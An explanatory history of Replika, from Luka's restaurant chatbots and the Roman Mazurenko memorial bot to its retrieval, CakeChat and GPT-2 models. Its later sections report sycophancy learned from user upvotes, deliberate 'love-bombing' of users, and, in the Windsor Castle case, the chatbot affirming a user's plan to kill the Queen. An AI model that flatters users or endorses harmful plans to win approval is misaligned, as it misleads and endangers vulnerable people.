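# Eugenia Kuyda's turn from Luka's restaurant chatbot to Replika, an AI friend

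## From restaurant recommendations to an AI friend, 2012 to 2017

Replika is a chatbot that people use for company and emotional support. The San Francisco company Luka released it in 2017, after about three years of building chatbots with more practical uses. The first of these, also called Luka, recommended restaurants. Eugenia Kuyda, the company's co-founder, came to software from journalism. In 2008, at 22, she was editing Afisha, a Moscow city magazine. Her co-founder, Philip Dudchuk, had a degree in computational linguistics, and they hired much of their team from the Russian search company Yandex, according to Casey Newton's (2016) article for The Verge, *Speak, Memory*.

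### A bank by text message, then restaurants

After business school, Kuyda worked for the businessman who had built Russia's first 4G mobile network. Around 2011 or 2012, they planned to put a bank on top of the phone company, so that a customer's prepaid phone balance would also serve as a bank account. Few Russians then owned smartphones or banked online, so SMS was the way to reach everyone. A bank that customers could text needed a chatbot, and Kuyda knew nothing about chatbots, as she recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2020 episode *Eugenia Kuyda*. Her prototype used a few if-then rules to match customers' messages to set replies. She made it friendly because customers who felt some connection to the bot would be less likely to leave.

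Kuyda took the prototype to three towns, most of which were very poor and had lost their factories, and interviewed people who had tried it. A woman who worked at a glass factory began to cry and said that no one really cared for her that much. Kuyda concluded that the technology was not ready for this kind of product but "humans are ready, unfortunately". Her boss and mentor told her to work on it. When she asked what the product was, he said she would figure it out.

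The team built conversation software first and looked for a use afterwards. It used restaurants as a simple demonstration that people could try. The first restaurant app was called IO. According to Springwise's *AI restaurant guide makes friendly recommendations*, the user typed a question as if texting a friend, without entering preferences beforehand. IO replied with a restaurant, its menu, prices and opening times, and the user could approve the suggestion or ask for more detail or a different restaurant. The app used those reactions to adjust its later recommendations.

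Luka, the app that followed, appeared on Product Hunt, a website where companies show new products, on 24 February 2015. A phone number that did the same job by text message appeared on 17 March, according to Product Hunt's *Luka* (2015). By then the team had left Russia. Y Combinator, the Californian start-up incubator, had accepted the company at the end of December 2014, and Kuyda told commenters on the phone number's page, Triest's *(704) 448-LUKA*, that the whole team had packed up and moved in a week.

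The app worked through a chat window. A user could put the phone away for a few hours and take up the conversation where it had stopped, as Reviewed's *AI app Luka knows where you're eating tonight* noted. Kuyda explained the rest in the *(704) 448-LUKA* comments. The software went through the user's earlier conversations to predict what they might like, and it drew its information about restaurants and dishes automatically from 15 sources, which ranged from user reviews to professional media. The text number could also book a table anywhere in San Francisco and the South Bay. One early user, having received the reply "Fine. Consider it done.", had to ask Kuyda whether that meant a reservation. (It did.)

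The company later trained a neural network, a program that picks up statistical patterns from examples, on 35 million lines of English text so that the restaurant bot could handle questions about vegetarian dishes, barbecue and valet parking. Newton reports this as routine product work, and nothing in the 2015 descriptions of the app suggests a companion. In a remark to Wired that Reviewed repeated, Kuyda said that people talked about artificial intelligence as science fiction and added, "We wanted to make it practical."

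### The messenger of March 2016

Kuyda said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that she forgot about the idea of a bot people could feel connected to because, once the company got into Y Combinator and moved to San Francisco, it was scrambling for funding. The team went on to try 40 or 50 chatbots.

In January 2016 Luka launched Marfa on the messaging service Telegram. It billed Marfa as a "Best Bot Friend Forever", a neural-network chatbot in which people could confide their hopes and fears. Kuyda presented it at a conference that July, where, according to VentureBeat's *How Luka created bots based on HBO's Silicon Valley* (2016), she said that the average user sent Marfa 45 texts a day and that people shared "very, very personal things". She also showed a set of bots that imitated characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. The team had very little text to build these from, since one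 of the main characters, Erlich Bachman, has few lines in the show. They added his tweets and the programme's subtitles to the scripts and reached about 4,500 data points.

On 31 March 2016 the company relaunched the Luka app as a messenger with many bots inside it. People could chat with one another and call in a bot to book dinner, play a game or fetch the news. A general bot, also called Luka, passed each request to the right specialist, such as @Foodie, which showed a map with its restaurant suggestions. *Introducing Luka messaging and his fleet of AI friends*, the launch post by Kuyda (2016), begins as ordinary product marketing but turns to emotional attachment. She wrote that the most important thing in conversation was "the feeling of emotional vulnerability and, ultimately, trust", and that the AI of the future "loves you. And you love it back." She described the company's mission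 as "to make Luka your friend".

It is hard to judge how seriously to take the slogan, because the product still handled practical tasks. In the comments on Product Hunt's *Luka 2.0*, Chris Messina called the relaunch "such an interesting pivot", meaning the move from restaurant tips to a general platform of bots. Kuyda promised another commenter that shopping and assistant tasks would arrive "very soon". Investors backed the company in that form. A week later, Vator's *Daily funding roundup* (2016) listed a $4.42 million round, led by Sherpa Capital, for "a free messaging app".

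### The Roman bot

By the time Kuyda published that post, she had been working privately on another bot for about two months. Her closest friend, Roman Mazurenko, had helped create Moscow's new nightlife and later founded a digital-magazine start-up. He shared her San Francisco apartment. A speeding car hit and killed him on 28 November 2015, while he was visiting Moscow to collect his visa. He left few traces online and had no grave. Kuyda reread the thousands of text messages he had sent her, and it occurred to her that a bot might imitate the way he wrote.

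Newton describes how the company made the bot. In February 2016 Kuyda asked her engineers to build a neural network in Russian, at first without telling them why, and they trained one on more than 30 million lines of Russian text. The resulting bot could produce general Russian but had no particular person's personality. Meanwhile, Kuyda copied hundreds of her exchanges with Mazurenko from Telegram and removed a handful that seemed too personal. Ten of his friends and relatives, including his parents, also agreed to contribute, and the collection came to more than 8,000 lines. The engineers then tuned the network to send one of Mazurenko's own messages whenever one could serve as an answer, and to fall back on generic Russian otherwise. Only a small percentage of the replies were in words he had written.

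This first version was a retrieval model (Newton's term is "selective"), which scores existing sentences on how well each would answer an incoming message and sends the one with the highest score. Kuyda later described it as roughly 10,000 messages and a model that re-ranked them, with a few scripts added. The millions of lines from other people probably mattered for the scoring, because a few thousand texts from one man are far too few for a network to learn which remarks tend to follow which.

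The method is attractive for a memorial because people wrote every sentence in the stock, so when the bot chose one of Mazurenko's, it kept his phrasing and his jokes. But the stock may not contain an answer to a given question. When Kuyda asked the new bot who its best friend was, it replied, "Don't show your insecurities". This didn't answer her question, but she thought it sounded like him.

By October 2016 the company had replaced this with a generative model, which writes its reply one word at a time. Based on the incoming message and the words already written, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats until the sentence is complete. It can therefore respond to questions nobody ever asked Mazurenko, but it can also produce sentences he would never have written, which is why Newton says only that the new sentences "theoretically" stayed in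 his voice. Luka faced the same trade-off between safe stock replies and riskier new ones in Replika and in CakeChat, the generative system it later released to other developers.

Kuyda announced the Roman bot on Facebook on 24 May 2016. Anyone with the Luka app could add @Roman and talk to it in Russian or English. Four friends separately told her that the project disturbed them and that they would not use it. Vasily Esmanov, who had worked with Mazurenko at a Moscow magazine, commented on her post that she had rushed it, that everything had come out "half-baked", and that Roman needed a memorial, but not this kind. Mazurenko's mother, Victoria, replied to him, "They continued Roman's life and saved ours." His father, who had a technical education and knew that the bot was just a program, was less enthusiastic. He found its replies hard to read, especially because some were wrong. Dima Ustinov,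 who was with Mazurenko when he died, worried that bots of this kind could let people hide from their grief.

Better software would resolve only one of these two kinds of objection. A generative model might have resolved the father's complaint about wrong answers. It would not have resolved Ustinov's objection, and it would have made matters worse for people who feared a convincing imitation of the dead.

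Kuyda learned how people used the bot from anonymised chat logs, which several users let her read and which she shared with Newton. People told the bot that they missed Mazurenko. One wrote to it repeatedly and at length about a bad time at work. "All those messages were about love," Kuyda said, or about things people had never had time to tell him. Newton concluded that the bot's main purpose had turned out to be listening, and this became the working idea behind Replika. The evidence for it was thin. Only hundreds of people had tried the bot, the logs came only from those who consented, and many of the writers were mourning Mazurenko. Strangers might not open up in the same way to a bot with no such history. Kuyda did have Marfa's figures to encourage her, and she later said that strangers, too, had used the Roman bot "as a confession booth".

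### From a copy of the user to a friend

Replika, which followed the Roman bot, was a cross between a diary and a personal assistant before it became an AI friend. As Newton described it in October 2016, it would ask its users about themselves and eventually learn to imitate their texting style. Kuyda imagined that it could grow into an avatar that haggled over the cable bill and organised outings on the user's behalf, and that would outlive the user as a memorial. The name fits this plan to copy the user. By then she had lost interest in restaurant bots and believed that a commercial chatbot had to evoke some emotion in its users.

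Strangers who tried the Roman bot also encouraged the change. Kuyda told Quartz (2017) that people wrote to the company asking for bots that copied themselves or someone they had lost. "I don't want to build a weather bot or a restaurant recommendation bot," she remembered thinking.

The Quartz reporter tested Replika for some months and found that it had two functions. The first was to copy the user. It began as a blank slate, learned from whatever the user typed (and, with permission, their Instagram and Twitter posts), and then talked to other people in an approximation of the user's manner. The reporter had started during a bad week and worried that the copy was "far more depressed" than they were. The second function was a private daily session in which the app asked about the best part of the day and had the user rate their mood from 1 to 10. The company had worked with psychologists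 on questions that would get people to answer frankly. The reporter's ratings began at around 4 and rose, which the reporter credited to the habit of going over each day and noticing that nothing terrible had happened.

In that account, the private half showed curiosity and enthusiasm, while the copy was curt, partly, Dudchuk admitted, because of how the conversation engine worked at the time. Users also wrote to the company about the private half, saying that they had few friends or nobody else who would listen. Dudchuk told Quartz about a user who had been considering suicide and had found the conversations a rare bright spot. The Daily Beast's *You'll never be alone again with this one weird chatbot trick* reports Kuyda saying in November 2017 that anonymous messages like these from test users had kept the team going. The messages reached the press through the company, and nobody could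 check them, but they explain why the company chose to develop the private half.

By the summer of 2017 the public description had changed. Koen's Product Hunt listing for the app, *Replika*, presents "your AI friend that you teach and grow through conversations", which keeps its user company and records their life in a journal. The only trace of the idea of copying the user is an offer to help "explore your personality". Outsiders were slower to drop that idea. On 25 October 2017 the media student Neb Nima (2017), in *Being Friends With Yourself*, still described Replika as a chance to befriend an artificial replica of oneself.

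Kuyda skips this middle stage in her later retellings. On the Lex Fridman Podcast she went straight from the Roman bot to 2016, when she told her sceptical engineers, "let's build an AI friend". She added that the company never presents a Replika as a copy of a real person, because imitating a particular person makes the problem "exponentially harder". That is a persuasive engineering reason for giving up the copy, but as history it does not fit what she told Quartz in 2017, when she looked forward to technology that would let people "build better copies of ourselves".

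Accounts of Replika's launch date differ. Some put it early in 2017, as the host does in The Cognitive Revolution's 2023 podcast episode *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, while others give November. Replika seems to have come out in stages. A few hundred people tested it before the company put it on Apple's App Store on 13 March 2017, the date Quartz gives, and more than 100,000 people downloaded it in the following months. They also needed an invitation code to use it, and commenters under the Product Hunt listing, which Innolope's *Replika* dates to 21 July, were still begging one another for codes. Nima places a further stage of the release in late August, and the Android version followed on 8 September, according to Apptopia's *Replika*. The app became free for anyone to use on 1 November. March 2017 is therefore the better date for Replika's first appearance,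 and November for its opening to everyone.

### Grief and the other origins

The November publicity established the story most people know. In The Daily Beast's version, Kuyda created the chatbot after a tragedy had driven her "to the edge of despair". Good contemporary evidence supports much of this. Newton, who interviewed her within a year of the death, reported that working on the Roman bot had changed her mind about what chatbots were for. The Replika prototype appeared within months of the Roman bot's release.

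Kuyda has since traced Replika further back, to the woman from the glass factory. She told the story to Fridman in 2020 and on The Cognitive Revolution in 2023, where she also said her motive came from a lonely childhood in 1990s Moscow. The woman's words differ between the two tellings (in the second she says that no one talks to her this way), which is unsurprising for a remark remembered for a decade. Neither Newton in 2016 nor Quartz in 2017 mentions the woman or the bank. The memory may well be accurate, but Kuyda was looking back long afterwards on a product that had already succeeded, and founders in that position tend to treat whatever came first as the product's origin.

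She also described an exercise from the years of failed bots. For a few weeks, she and her team rated their daily conversations from one, for those they would pay to avoid, to ten, for those they would pay to have. Calls to the cable company and other conversations with a task scored one. Conversations with therapists and old friends scored highest, and the team noticed that they had done most of the talking in them. Kuyda reasoned that a chatbot that listened might be easier to build than a witty one. She places this before Mazurenko's death. If she has the order right, the main idea of Replika came before the Roman bot, and the logs only confirmed it.

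The dated documents don't establish whether the idea of an AI friend came before Mazurenko's death and the Roman bot. The launch post about making Luka "your friend" came out nearly eight weeks before the public could talk to the Roman bot, but four months after Mazurenko died. By Newton's chronology, Kuyda had already typed her first message to the bot around the end of February, about three months after the death. Marfa is stronger evidence that the idea was independent. The company launched it in January, before Kuyda asked for the Russian network, as a bot to confide in that didn't imitate a dead friend. But Marfa also came out after the accident, and no one has said when work on it began. The only evidence from before the accident on 28 November 2015 is restaurant apps with a friendly tone.

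Most likely, the company was already interested in companionable bots, and Mazurenko's death and the response to his bot turned that interest into its whole business. The commercial failure of its earlier bots also contributed. By 2016 investors and technology companies had decided that chatbots were the next apps. This baffled Kuyda, because her team had already built most of the bots that others were now announcing, and hardly anyone had used them. She recalled pitching the company's bots to a reporter around then and admitting, when he asked, that she didn't use any of them herself. He then asked whether she talked to any chatbot at all, and she told him about the one she had made of her dead friend.

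## How the early Replika chose its replies, and what CakeChat released

Kuyda estimated that in March 2018 neural networks supplied about half of Replika's side of a conversation and prewritten scripts the rest (Fong, 2018, *Emobots*). She expected the networks' share to reach 90% within the year. In a Replika slide deck, *Building an Emotional Conversation with Deep Learning*, Luka's engineers explained how the scripts and networks worked together.

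The slides are undated, but Time.Graphics' *Birth of Replika*, an online timeline, links to the original in a folder called "scai2017" in Luka's research repository. SCAI (2017), a workshop on conversational search, was held in Amsterdam on 1 October 2017, so the slides may be some months older than Kuyda's estimate.

### One message through the system

Suppose a user writes, "I can't wait until I graduate." Replika handles the message within a scenario, a flow chart for one kind of conversation, such as small talk. The scenario contains prewritten lines and the conditions for moving between them, and it can call several models. The slides list these models but don't specify their order, so the order here is only a plausible one.

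A parser looks for names and for keywords that the engineers coded by hand. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, label the message as positive or negative, assign it an emotion, check it for negation and flag it if the user is saying something about themselves. The example shows how such labels can go wrong, since "can't" is a negation but the sentence is a happy one. (For photographs, the system had other models that recognised faces, objects and pets and came up with a question about the picture.)

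The next step is what the engineers called fuzzy matching. A scenario might have a branch for users who write "I'm about to finish university". Our user has used almost none of those words, so a keyword search would miss the connection. The matching model converts both sentences into lists of numbers and uses these to estimate whether the sentences mean the same thing. If it judges that they do, the scenario follows that branch, and the user gets a line that someone wrote for that situation.

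If no branch fits, the scenario can use a retrieval model, like the first version of the Roman bot, or a generative model, like the version that replaced it. The retrieval model's stored sentences included sets of lines on particular topics and responses to what users say about themselves.

### How the retrieval model ranked its sentences

In *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System* (2017), three Luka engineers, Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev, described a research version of the retrieval model. It turns each sentence into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The model uses two recurrent networks, which read word by word and keep a running memory of what they have read. One processes the user's message and the other processes the candidate replies, each reading both forwards and backwards. The matching score is the cosine of the angle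 between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The vectors are useful only if training has brought messages close to suitable replies. The engineers trained the networks on 79 million pairs of tweets and replies. For each tweet they also needed a wrong reply, which they could take from some other pair. The triplet ranking loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, compares the two. It requires the right reply to outscore the wrong one by at least a set margin, and it equals the amount by which the network falls short:

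loss = max(0, m − s(c, r) + s(c, w))

Here c is the message, r its real reply, w the wrong reply and s the matching score. The margin m was 0.05.

As an example with invented scores, suppose the real reply to "I can't wait until I graduate" is "What college do you go to?" and it scores 0.62. If a wrong reply such as "Here you are" scores 0.20, the sum is 0.05 − 0.62 + 0.20 = −0.37, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the comparison. If the wrong reply is instead "How many jobs have you had since leaving university?" and it scores 0.60, the loss is 0.05 − 0.62 + 0.60 = 0.03, and training adjusts the network to push the two scores apart.

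Most wrong replies picked at random are like "Here you are" and soon stop being useful in training. The engineers therefore searched each batch of 512 pairs for the wrong reply with the highest score, a technique called hard negative mining. They skipped any that outscored the real reply, because these extreme cases tend to spoil the training.

### Why it echoed the user

The basic model could respond to a message by repeating or rephrasing it. When the engineers gave it "I can't wait until I graduate" and let it choose from all the replies and messages in their test set, its first choice was the same sentence. In another of their examples, it answered "What is the purpose of living?" with "What is the purpose of existence?"

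The cause is the training data. People who reply to a tweet about lunch usually mention food, so a network can reach a low loss by matching subjects, and no sentence matches a message's subject better than the message itself. The randomly chosen wrong replies used in training don't correct this, because they are nearly always about a different subject.

To remedy this, the engineers added the message itself to the possible wrong replies, so w in the formula can now be c. The loss is positive whenever the message scores nearly as high against itself as the real reply does, so the network has to learn what makes a sentence an answer as well as what it is about. Up to half of the wrong replies in a training batch were copies of the message.

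Fedorenko and colleagues tested the result on 509 pairs of sentences from human text conversations. The table below gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the real reply ranks higher.

| | Basic model | Basic model with exact copies deleted | Hard wrong replies | Hard wrong replies, including the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
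| Real reply in the top 10 | 45% | 48% | 54% | 53% |
| Average position of the user's message (0 is first) | 0.9 | – | 0.49 | 19.43 |

The slides present this as a complete success ("got rid of context echoing!") and give gains of 40% in average precision and 20% in recall, the share of real replies near the top. These are relative gains, consistent with the rises from 0.12 to 0.17 in precision and from 45% to 53% in recall. The paper gives a more cautious account, in which the user's own message still scored 0.09 higher on average than the real reply and so could still outrank it.

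Deleting exact copies from the basic model's results, which requires no retraining, achieved most of the gain in average precision, bringing it to 0.16. This filter can't catch paraphrases, though, and the retrained model's top choices in the published examples contain far fewer of them. The retrained model can still repeat a message where that is appropriate. For "Hello", it ranked "Hello" third, just below "Hey, sweetie" and "How's life?".

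A good ranking model could not make up for a poor stock of sentences. The improved model ranked "Lust, greed, and corruption" first among replies to "What are your strengths?" In the app, Luka controlled much of the stock, and another classifier removed candidates that seemed irrelevant, however highly they ranked. The app's version of the model used the recent conversation as well as the last message, and the engineers credited this change with a 10% improvement in users' reactions.

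### CakeChat

Luka released part of its generative technology to other developers in early 2018 under the name CakeChat. Artem Rodichev, who led the company's AI team, called it "a part of Replika AI technology" in RE-WORK's *Would you call Siri your friend?*, and Kuyda told Fong that it was the part responsible for empathy.

The documentation for lukalabs' *CakeChat* (2018) describes a chain of recurrent networks. The encoder turns each of the last three messages, up to 30 tokens long (a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark), into a vector and combines the vectors into a summary of the conversation so far. The decoder writes a reply of up to 32 tokens and receives the summary again at every step. The encoder and decoder each have two recurrent layers of 768 units. The decoder also receives one of five emotion labels: neutral, joy, anger, sadness or fear.

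Put as a formula, the model estimates how probable a reply is, given the previous messages C and the emotion label e, by multiplying the probabilities of its words:

P(reply | C, e) = P(w₁ | C, e) × P(w₂ | w₁, C, e) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, C, e)

Each w is a token, and n is at most 32. Every factor depends on the label, so changing the label from "joy" to "anger" can change every word of the reply.

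The engineers trained the model on about 50 million Twitter dialogues, or 11 gigabytes of text, after removing links, retweets and long messages. They used their own classifier to label each message with an emotion. The decoder learned which words are common in joyful tweets and which are common in angry ones. When someone selects "anger", the model becomes more likely to use wording typical of angry tweets.

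The developer or another program has to supply CakeChat's emotion label, because CakeChat does not work it out from the conversation. If neither does, the server uses "neutral". CakeChat can also take a topic or a speaker's identity in place of an emotion, using the same calculation. Because a sad reply reflects the label and the training tweets, it is not evidence that the system feels sad or understands why the user might be.

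Kuyda told Fong, "Of course Replika doesn't understand anything," and described it as algorithms that together "create a sense of understanding". Rodichev was more ambitious, telling RE-WORK about an AI that could "understand and use human emotions". But he conceded in the same interview that sarcasm was hard to detect and that text alone does not always reveal how a person feels. He also named data as the main obstacle, since a bot that talks like a good friend needs a great many conversations between friends. Facebook and Google had such conversations, while Luka had public tweets, many of them presumably between strangers.

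### Four ways to produce a reply

The decoder assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate procedure uses those probabilities to build a sentence. Sampling picks each word at random according to its probability, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly it favors likely words. Beam search starts with a handful of the most probable partial replies, extends each by a word, keeps only the most probable results and repeats. CakeChat can send the output of either procedure directly or generate several candidates and rerank them, which gives it four modes.

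Reranking deals with a familiar weakness of generative chatbots. "I don't know" is an acceptable response to a huge range of messages, so it turns up often in the training data and gets a high probability almost everywhere. CakeChat's remedy uses a second model that runs in reverse and estimates how probable the user's message is, given the reply. A vague reply fits thousands of messages and so makes any particular one improbable. A specific reply narrows them down. In this sense it shares more information with the message, and the method takes its name, maximum mutual information, from that. A standard form of the score is:

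score = (1 − λ) × log P(reply | message) + λ × log P(message | reply)

The weight λ sets how much the reverse model counts. Suppose the user asks, "What should I do after I graduate?" The numbers here are illustrative. The forward model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.02 and "Travel before you look for a job" a probability of 0.001, so the vague reply is twenty times as likely. The reverse model gives the user's question a probability of 0.000001 after "I don't know" and 0.0001 after the advice to travel. With λ at one half, the ranking depends on the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.00000002 for "I don't know" and 0.0000001 for the advice. The advice ranks higher because its product is five times as large.

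This kind of reranking takes longer because a second network has to score every candidate. The engineers noted in Replika's slides that it gave more varied replies but was "slow", and that beam search was steadier but less varied. They also lowered the probability of swear words during sampling.

### What Luka released and what it kept

Developers received the code and the weights, the numbers that training had produced, so they could run the model as it was or train it further on their own text. The Apache 2.0 licence allowed them to change the software and use it commercially. Rodichev wrote in a comment under dmitry_pyanov's Product Hunt listing, *CakeChat*, that the company wanted researchers to be able to train dialogue models on other data and adapt them to their own needs.

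Luka withheld the 50 million Twitter dialogues, citing Twitter's privacy policy. The release also left out users' conversations with Replika, the scripts and the rest of the app's machinery. Even the emotion classifier seems to have stayed at the company, since lukalabs pointed developers who wanted to label their own text to an outside tool, DeepMoji. (The small set of sentence pairs from the echo experiments was public separately.)

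The release therefore did not let anyone rebuild Replika. One commenter on Product Hunt asked whether a trained model could be moved from a Replika account to CakeChat on a home computer, but the documentation describes no way to do this. CakeChat worked from three messages and a label, and it stored no facts about the user.

### The 85% figure

Users could mark a reply with a like or a dislike. In its slides, Replika gave its "overall conversation quality" as 85%, measured by the share of likes. The team had only 12 GPUs for all its training and experiments, and training a model from scratch took about a week. The system handled around 30 million internal requests a day, and replies took no more than 100 milliseconds.

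Likes are a reasonable way to compare two versions of a model if similar users see both, and the engineers ran such A/B tests for their improvements. The 85% figure is harder to interpret. Users reacted to only a few thousand messages a day, out of millions, and those who did may not be typical. The figure also covers the whole conversation, so if around half of that was scripted, it reflects the work of Luka's writers as well as its networks. A like shows only that a reply pleased someone at that moment. Users can like replies that are false or merely flattering, and the figure doesn't measure whether anyone felt less lonely a month later.

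### Archived

The engineers had left out attention, a mechanism that lets a decoder look back at particular words in the input, because they had found that it slowed replies and gave "no quality boost". Transformers, which are built around attention, soon overtook recurrent networks, and Replika had begun to use them by May 2019. The abstract of a talk about the app at SCAI's *WWW'19 special* (2019) mentions a "freshly adopted" selection model based on BERT, a transformer from Google, alongside rules and generative models that the team had improved by reinforcement learning (training by reward).

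CakeChat's code last changed on 25 May 2020, and Luka archived the project. In a note at the top of the documentation, Luka says that CakeChat is unmaintained and that transformer-based dialogue models "work better", and recommends that developers use models of that kind, such as Microsoft's DialoGPT, instead.

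## GPT-3 and the move to Luka's own models

In 2020 Luka joined the beta test of a service from OpenAI, a San Francisco AI laboratory, that sold developers access to GPT-3, the strongest transformer language model at the time. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, or weights. The model ran on OpenAI's computers, and Luka sent it text and received text back over the internet. Kuyda remembered sitting in a conference room with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a demonstration and realising that general-purpose language models had arrived. This account comes from TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), a machine-made summary of her May 2025 interview with the technology programme TBPN.

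### A conversation as a text to continue

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so to get a reply, the engineers had to write the conversation as a document that would naturally continue with Replika's next line. An invented example is "Below is a chat between two friends, Maya and Leo. Maya writes: I failed my driving test again. Leo writes back:". The most likely continuation is something a friend would say to Maya, and the app can show her that as the reply. When she answers, the software adds the reply and her answer to the document and sends it to GPT-3 again.

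Denis Fedorenko, one of the engineers behind the echo experiments, showed a prompt of this kind in his 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API и что из этого вышло* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API and what came of it"). He praised GPT-3's replies and liked having OpenAI run the model. He listed the cost, the lack of direct access to the model for experiments, and the need to comply with OpenAI's terms of use as drawbacks. Kuyda gave similar reasons on The Cognitive Revolution in 2023. She said that other companies' models were expensive and their owners could change the rules any day, while Luka wanted to train on its users' feedback and set its own guardrails.

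An anonymous online timeline, Time.Graphics' *From GPT-3 to In-House Intelligence*, says that OpenAI's limits on adult content and erotic roleplay prompted Luka's move to its own models. It links to Fedorenko's slides, but they don't mention sexual content. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* first gives the company's stated reasons, which were to add features faster and control the model better, and mentions OpenAI's limits only as a possible further reason.

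The claim is plausible but unproven. "Terms of use" could cover such limits, and Kuyda has acknowledged that users had access to unfiltered models for years. GPT-3 also returned to Replika as an optional setting in February 2023, the month the company's restriction of erotic roleplay became public. But Kuyda presented that option as part of a general upgrade, and neither she nor Fedorenko names sexual content as a reason for leaving OpenAI.

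### Training a replacement

Luka needed a model that it could train in reasonable time on limited hardware, that matched GPT-3's conversational quality and that could handle the app's traffic. The engineers chose GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. They fine-tuned it on Twitter dialogues, using training settings from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, and tried versions with 117, 345 and 774 million parameters.

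They tested each version in two ways. Before release they measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the words of real replies:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (log P(w₁) + … + log P(wₙ)))

Here P(w) is the probability the model assigned to each of the n words a person wrote, based on the words before it. A model that gives every word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better. In the live app, the engineers compared upvote share, the same measure as the earlier share of likes. Fedorenko warned that quality did not always rise in a straight line with size.

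Luka had kept GPT-3's past replies and users' votes on them, so its engineers next trained the 774-million-parameter model on the upvoted replies. They then did the same with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, GPT-2 XL. Training it required graphics processors with at least 32 gigabytes of memory, and the engineers split the data structures used in training across several processors so that no single one had to hold everything. To save money, they rented discounted cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time. Fedorenko concluded that the result was of higher quality than the OpenAI service.

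### How a smaller model could win

GPT-2 XL has less than 1% of the parameters of the largest GPT-3, though the slides don't give the size of the GPT-3 version that Luka used, so the gap may have been narrower. GPT-2 XL could still win on upvotes because Luka trained it for what the votes measured.

Suppose half of GPT-3's replies are warm and half are flat, and users rate every one. They upvote 90% of the warm replies and 60% of the flat ones, so GPT-3's upvote share is 75%. In 200 replies, the warm ones get 90 upvotes and the flat ones get 60. A model that perfectly imitates only the upvoted replies will be warm 60% of the time (90 of 150). Its upvote share will be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, three points higher than GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 could have written all of the same replies.

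The same holds in general. If u is the chance that users upvote a particular reply, GPT-3's upvote share is the average of u over its replies, and the perfect imitator's share is:

average of u² ÷ average of u

This is higher than the average of u whenever some replies are more popular than others. In practice, GPT-2 imitates imperfectly and loses part of the gain through clumsy replies, so the method works only if the popular replies are simple enough for a small model to learn, as they probably are in short, friendly chat. Luka limited both the input and the output to 100 tokens, roughly 75 English words, which Fedorenko judged sufficient. Votes on messages that short don't test whether a model can summarise a contract or follow a long argument, where GPT-3 would have had the advantage.

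The size of Luka's gain in positive ratings is less certain than its direction. Time.Graphics reports a rise from 71% to 85% during 2021, but Luka had already reported 85% in slides from around 2017, so the two sets of figures can't belong to one continuous series.

### Two thousand candidates a second

Replika handled more than 10 million messages a day in 2021, or about 116 a second on average. Traffic varied, so the engineers planned for 200 requests a second. The model wrote ten candidate replies per request for reranking, or 2,000 a second at that rate.

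The engineers made this affordable in several ways. They stored the model's numbers at lower precision and processed requests in batches. They also saved the results of the attention calculation for earlier words so that the model didn't have to repeat it for each new word. Finally, they adjusted the number of candidate replies to the load, so someone writing at a busy hour could get a reply chosen from fewer candidates.

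### What approval rewards

Training a model on upvotes can teach it habits its developers didn't want. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that Replika's replies had become so brief because Luka had trained "a little bit too much" on feedback from users, who liked "shorter, sweeter messages".

Excessive agreement was a more serious result. In an undated post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*, the company explained that people upvote replies that agree with them, so the model can learn to produce replies that people like rather than accurate ones. Agreement can also be unpleasant, as in the company's example of a user who writes "I'm not good enough" and gets a reply confirming it because the model takes the sentence literally.

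To counter this, the team wrote several hundred sample answers on difficult subjects such as racism, violence and abuse, and fine-tuned the model on them. The company said this worked "reasonably well in short contexts" but did not fully solve the problem. For messages about self-harm, it stopped using generated replies and returned to the older retrieval method, with answers that people had checked in advance.

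Votes were only one cause. According to TBPN Digest, Kuyda said in May 2025 that Luka had also deliberately made early Replikas "love-bomb" their users, or shower them with affection, to make up for weak models. Users who feel adored may forgive replies that make little sense. Kuyda was commenting on an update that had made ChatGPT fawn on its users, which reminded her of Replika around 2021.

### The Windsor Castle case

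Kuyda then gave an example of where such agreement had led. In the summary, a user told his Replika in 2019 or 2020 that he was thinking of killing the Queen, the model went along with it, and he travelled to Windsor Castle. This actually happened in 2021, according to Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*. Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, joined Replika on 2 December, and police arrested him in the castle's private grounds on Christmas Day with a loaded crossbow.

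By then Luka had probably replaced GPT-3. Alan D. Thompson, an AI consultant, recorded that Replika was running on GPT-2 XL as of February 2022. A model trained on upvotes therefore probably wrote many of the replies Chail received. Replika also still used scripts, and the court did not examine which part of the system produced which sentence.

Chail called his Replika Sarai. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered "that's very wise" and said he could do it even if she was at Windsor, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported from the court. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that would be all right. On 18 December, when he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming, it agreed that it was "a robot through and through", but the next day it told him that their love was real.

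The chatbot did not give Chail the idea. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan early in 2021, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he opened the app. Some of Sarai's replies also discouraged him. On 11 December, after he wrote that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it, and the judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

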